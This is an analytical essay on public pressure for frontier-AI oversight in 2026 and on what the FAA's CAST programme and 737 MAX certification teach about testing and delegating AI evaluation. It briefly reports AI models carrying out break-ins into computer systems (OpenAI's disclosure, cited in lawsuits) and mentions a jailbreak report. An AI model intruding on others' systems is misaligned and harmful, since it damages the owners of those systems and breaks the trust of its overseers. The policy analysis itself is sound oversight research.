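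Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's demand for looser limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway. Employees seem to have much less influence when meeting their demand would mean losing a customer.

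In September the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slower pace. The July statement may have made that easier for them by showing that their own staff would approve, but the events before the statement explain more, because employees and laboratory heads were probably both reacting to them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists these events. In April Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed its models' break-ins.

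The companies also had their own interests. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so one worried about the race would like the government to slow everyone. The title of the Axios article refers to this problem. A few days before the employees' statement, other companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models, and Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't signed it. Rules for pacing could also slow developers of open models, which compete with Anthropic's products. None of this shows that the signatories were insincere.

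As of early December, the US government doesn't appear to have started the work the statement's signatories asked for. Trump opposed slowing development, and the White House accord that followed in September contains no way to pace it. The companies will find it awkward to call the idea unreasonable later, because over a thousand people have publicly signed the statement.

### A lawsuit against five developers

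On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on a California law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, and they quote the companies' leaders on the chance of disaster.

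To sue under that law, a group has to show that it lost money or property. The four groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the case may get past this stage. A judge would still have to decide whether a general law on business practices can justify halting an industry. A halt is much more than state lawmakers were willing to order, and a judge could reasonably leave the decision to them.

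The companies didn't respond publicly on the day, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since, so the suit can't yet have caused much. Amodei published a plan for legislation 18 days later, but he had already called for a slowdown in September, before the suit.

Florida's case against OpenAI looks like a more promising example of pressure working. The state sued in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that a spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But the pause may have begun before Florida's request, and OpenAI was also dealing with break-ins by its models and critical press coverage. OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2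 Astra in November, though it may have trained that model before the pause. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

Party politics doesn't explain these cases well. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, while the four groups sued just after Democrats had won control of Congress. Lawsuits also depend less on public attention than letters do. A judge has to address a complaint even if newspapers have lost interest, and if the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could help outside scrutiny even if the groups lose.

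### Does pressure make things worse?

One objection is that a company or government under pressure will do whatever looks good and takes the least effort. The September accord supports this, since it had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Companies can also warn about a danger while resisting rules against it. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* made this accusation against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft after they publicly warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks. But an empty promise can become useful later. Without the promise Google DeepMind made in Seoul, the British lawmakers could not have accused it of breaking its word.

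Companies can also wait until the public loses interest and then work on the details, as lobbyists did while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, revisited the theory after a decade of angry populist politics and judged that quiet politics seemed to persist. General concern about AI has held up since 2023, but AI issues compete with one another for attention, and in 2026 data centres may have attracted more of it than model testing did.

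The most worrying objection is that pressure encourages secrecy. A regulator who faces a larger loss L from exposure can either stop being lenient or make exposure less likely. In the example above, a scandal raised L to 25, and with the probability of exposure p at 0.1, the regulator did its job. If officials respond by restricting who sees the results, and p falls to 0.06, the expected loss drops from 2.5 to 1.5. The regulator will then be lenient again, and the public will know less than it did before the scandal.

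Growing public alarm about Mythos may have contributed to officials' decision to pause CAISI's public reports in June 2026. The officials cited security, and no evidence shows that they were trying to avoid embarrassment. Members of Congress and Protect Democracy, which filed a lawsuit, have challenged the secrecy, but officials have mostly maintained it so far.

### What can outlast attention

American car safety is an encouraging precedent. In 1965 Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and the resulting scandal lasted a few months and put car safety on front pages. In September 1966 Congress passed a law allowing the federal government to set safety standards for cars. Nader wasn't the only cause, since road deaths had been rising and the Senate had already held hearings.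 The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration grew out of that law. Decades later, its researchers still crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards, as ABC News describes.

A legal duty is the most durable result of public pressure on frontier AI. SB 53 requires a safety report with each new frontier model whether or not AI is in the news, and a company that wants to end the duty has to persuade a legislature or a court. The duty may still be weak, since lawmakers can respond to public attention by passing a law that requires very little.

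A reporting date is weaker but easier to get. The accord's signatories agreed to one for hiring auditors about two months after signing, without any new law.

Unlike a letter, a funded body can keep looking for problems that the public doesn't know about. But funding alone didn't protect CAISI in 2026. To be as durable as the car-safety agency, CAISI would need a law that defines its job and requires it to publish. The new Congress could write one in January. Voters ignore details like a clause on when CAISI must publish, so campaigners would have to keep watching that clause after news coverage of the bill ended.

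## Aviation: one regulator, two results

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has worked closely with airlines and aircraft makers for decades. In one programme, it pooled safety data with these companies, including Boeing, while deaths on US airlines fell steeply. In another, it let Boeing employees do most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

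### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

After a series of fatal crashes, the White House set up a commission on aviation safety in August 1996. In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year, with members from government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions. *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, describes joint teams that analyse a type of accident and work out how to carry out the remedies.

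CAST began by studying past crashes and later turned to data from ordinary flights. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a shared database with data from operators that account for 99% of US commercial airline flights. The database combines government data with data that companies provide voluntarily. The FAA later told Congress that it included over 30 million digital flight records.

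The terrain warning system, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to the ground, shows how the process works. Voluntary reports revealed that the system sometimes gave alerts when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore them. Analysts used the shared data to find what triggered the false alerts. CAST then drew up two measures to reduce false alerts, and pilots reported fewer of them.

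People report more if they don't expect punishment. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway. The crew reported the mistake and explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. Pilots who feared for their licences might have kept quiet, since the airport had no control tower and no controller had watched them land.

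The protection covers honest mistakes, misunderstandings and flawed procedures, which the FAA tries to correct with training or better procedures. It doesn't cover reckless behaviour or a refusal to fix the problem, and the FAA can ground an airline that won't comply.

CAST's members have adopted more than 100 safety measures. Airlines adopt them voluntarily, but inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. Analysts use the shared data to assess whether a measure worked. Since 2018 every scheduled US airline has had to run a formal system for finding and managing risks, so the voluntary programme operates alongside binding rules.

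### How much of the 83% belongs to cooperation

The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA, or about 16% a year. The agency credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *CAST Safety Enhancements*, an online reference article, dates the fall to 2007 and credits CAST's measures alone. The FAA's wording is more accurate. Terrain warning systems, for example, had become compulsory by 2005, so regulation deserves part of the credit for their benefit. The White House commission also set its goal after an unusually bad period, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway.

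Fatal crashes are now so rare that one accident can change the rate sharply. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a government performance report, gives 0.1 deaths per 100 million people on board US airlines in fiscal year 2018 and 0.65 in 2019. But the rate stayed below 0.8 in every year from 2016 to 2020, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. CAST probably deserves a good part of the credit, though nobody can say exactly how much.

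These statistics leave out foreign airlines, including the two that lost 737 MAX aircraft. Both crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, when the FAA easily met its target of 5.9 deaths per 100 million.

Sharing data also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes independently of the FAA, found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach. The FAA had also failed to regularly review the available data or act on recommendations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), the text of a bill responding to the collision.

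### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

American law lets the FAA appoint people outside the agency to check that an aircraft meets its rules. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years because it has too few specialists to check everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme established in 2005, experienced manufacturers could appoint and manage these people themselves.

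About 1,500 authorised representatives at Boeing acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers controlled much of their communication with the FAA's specialists. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for roughly every 60 representatives.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks (87%).

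Delegation on this scale was common. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and US airlines had an excellent safety record in those years. The share of delegated work therefore can't explain the crashes by itself. But on the MAX, the FAA also delegated the review of safety documents for a new flight-control system, which it had originally planned to do itself.

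### What the FAA did not know about the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

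The House committee reconstructed what Boeing knew from internal emails and test records.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing passed this on |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and training | The committee found no evidence that the representative who agreed to this told the FAA |
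| March 2016 | Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speeds | FAA flight-test staff knew, but the offices handling pilot training and oversight of Boeing didn't |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activation | The representative didn't tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the planes | Boeing acknowledged it only after the first crash |

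Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's representatives knew about the 10-second test, but no rule required Boeing to report it. The representatives' job was to check whether the plane complied with regulations, which they could do without telling the FAA everything that worried them.

Hours after approving the March 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The FAA was partly at fault, since its flight-test staff hadn't told their colleagues about the change.

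### Pressure inside Boeing and the FAA

Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discounts could have totaled nearly $400 million. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

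In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA's own specialists faced pressure too. Their managers overruled them when they judged a rudder cable design on the MAX and the lightning protection on the Boeing 787 unsafe. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, one person compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

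Fines gave Boeing little reason to change. In a 2015 settlement covering 13 enforcement cases, it agreed to pay $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit from 2010 to 2015 was over $80 billion.

### Two crashes and the findings of 2020

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, on the same plane, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while a different crew tried to counter it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

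The MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had.

Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots, and the missing log entry did deprive the second Lion Air crew of useful information. But airliners have to survive ordinary mistakes, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual that could have helped the crew understand what was happening.

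In September 2020 the House committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They attributed the weak oversight to regulatory capture. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation, begun under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

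The evidence of regulatory capture is stronger here than in any of the AI cases, because Boeing acted to influence decisions and FAA managers repeatedly sided with it against their own experts. But the best-documented of these disputes concerned rudder cables and lightning, neither of which caused the crashes. A company can also deceive a regulator it hasn't captured, and concealment and a shortage of expert attention explain more about MCAS than capture does.

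### What changed after the 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Brundage and colleagues note that it limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and gives the FAA a say in which company employees act on the agency's behalf. Congress later added annual training for those employees.

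Two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the MAX. The process was inadequate because it didn't ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent and didn't deal properly with new technology in old designs. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule for certifying changed versions of existing aircraft. The FAA had used that rule to approve the MAX as a descendant of a 1967 plane.

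In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-flight. The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX planes a month, a penalty more severe than a small fine but less severe than grounding the fleet. It had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

The FAA had also taken away Boeing's right to make the final safety check on each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns making the checks from September 2025, and that the FAA restored Boeing's full powers in July 2026 after both had produced similar findings. Comparing the company's results with the government's was a sensible way to test delegation. But Boeing knew that the FAA was making the comparison, so the results show less about how Boeing will behave when nobody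 is checking.

The FAA has become more willing to make Boeing wait. It approved the largest version of the MAX in October 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing had planned to introduce that plane around 2020.

The FAA's oversight still has gaps. An April 2026 audit examined a device in the MAX's engines that can send oil into the plane's air supply after a bird strike, filling the cockpit with smoke. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that the FAA had largely followed its policies but hadn't fully resolved several of the accident investigators' concerns.

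### The two programmes on the five tests

| Test | CAST and confidential reporting | Certification of the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Operators covering 99% of US airline flights shared data | Boeing's representatives had the information but often didn't pass it on |
| Capacity | Industry and government specialists shared the analysis | About 45 FAA staff oversaw 1,500 representatives |
| Independence | Industry helped choose the measures | Boeing employees made most of the findings, and FAA managers overruled experts |
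| Disclosure | Individual reports stayed confidential, but crash records were public | Pilots, airlines and parts of the FAA didn't know important facts |
| Consequence | Inspectors could increase surveillance or ground an airline | The FAA could refuse or withdraw approval, but grounded the plane only after the second crash |

CAST did well even though it wasn't independent of the industry. It didn't decide whether a company could sell a product, so an honest report rarely threatened a sale. A crash on one airline can also frighten passengers away from the others, so competitors have a reason to help each other. Boeing, in contrast, stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the FAA decided that pilots needed simulator training.

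CAST was also harder for one company to steer because its members included unions and rival airlines, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Certification, by contrast, mostly involved Boeing and an office that depended on Boeing's engineers.

CAST has also had trouble with the capacity to use the information that airlines share. In February 2026 an audit found that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee United Airlines' maintenance properly, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). WTOP reported that inspectors also had difficulty accessing and using United's safety data.

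The comparison is somewhat unfair because certification is the harder job. CAST mostly studied aircraft that had already flown millions of times, while the FAA had to judge a new one. Pre-release testing of AI models is more like certification, because the tester has little experience of the product and the company is waiting to sell it.

### How far the analogy extends to AI

US airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, which often gives analysts enough data to tell whether a safety measure works. Frontier laboratories replace their models every few months, and serious public incidents are still too few for that kind of analysis. Unlike an airliner crash, which is impossible to miss, harm caused by a model can also go untraced.

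Aviation regulators also have detailed standards for most of what they certify. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) finds that, even in aviation, traditional certification is inadequate for opaque and unpredictable AI systems. Standards bodies have therefore concentrated on less critical uses, such as route planning. American laboratories don't need a certificate to release a model, so CAISI has no equivalent of the FAA's power to withhold certification.

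Crash investigation is independent too. The NTSB is not part of the FAA, so it could blame the FAA for the Washington collision. Frontier AI has no equivalent body, and UK AISI investigated its own accident in July 2026.

*Beyond Training* (2026) nevertheless recommends separating incident reports from liability, and keeping the company, regulator and investigator apart. Without that separation, it argues, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. A government could make both changes before it has much accident data. The FAA can ground a dangerous plane without punishing the pilot who reported the fault. By contrast, Amazon's jailbreak report in June 2026 led to the suspension of a model that Amazon itself sold.

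*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that aviation's technical standards may not suit AI, but that documentation, clear responsibility and independent validation are still useful. The MAX's chief project engineer approved the MCAS redesign without knowing that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to counter it. A laboratory executive who signs off on a model could easily be as uninformed, unless someone is required to show them the worst test results.

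Brundage and colleagues conclude from the MAX that AI auditors must be genuinely independent third parties. The MAX case is a good reason to worry about auditors chosen by the company, but outsiders can also miss problems if they see only what the company sends them. Boeing's representatives worked inside the company and knew about the dangerous test. They needed a way to report directly to the FAA, protection if they used it, and a duty to report serious concerns as well as violations.

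Delegation is also harder to defend in AI. The FAA meant to delegate only work that was familiar and low-risk, and very little about a new frontier model is both. A government could let a laboratory run routine tests and then check a sample of the results itself, as the FAA did with Boeing's finished planes. Government staff would examine new capabilities and safeguards themselves.

Boeing changed MCAS during certification, and most of the officials who needed to know didn't find out. Laboratories can also change a model or its safeguards after a government has tested them. Testing agreements could require laboratories to report every significant change before release and give testers time to repeat the affected tests. Governments could add that requirement now, without waiting for accident statistics or settled standards.
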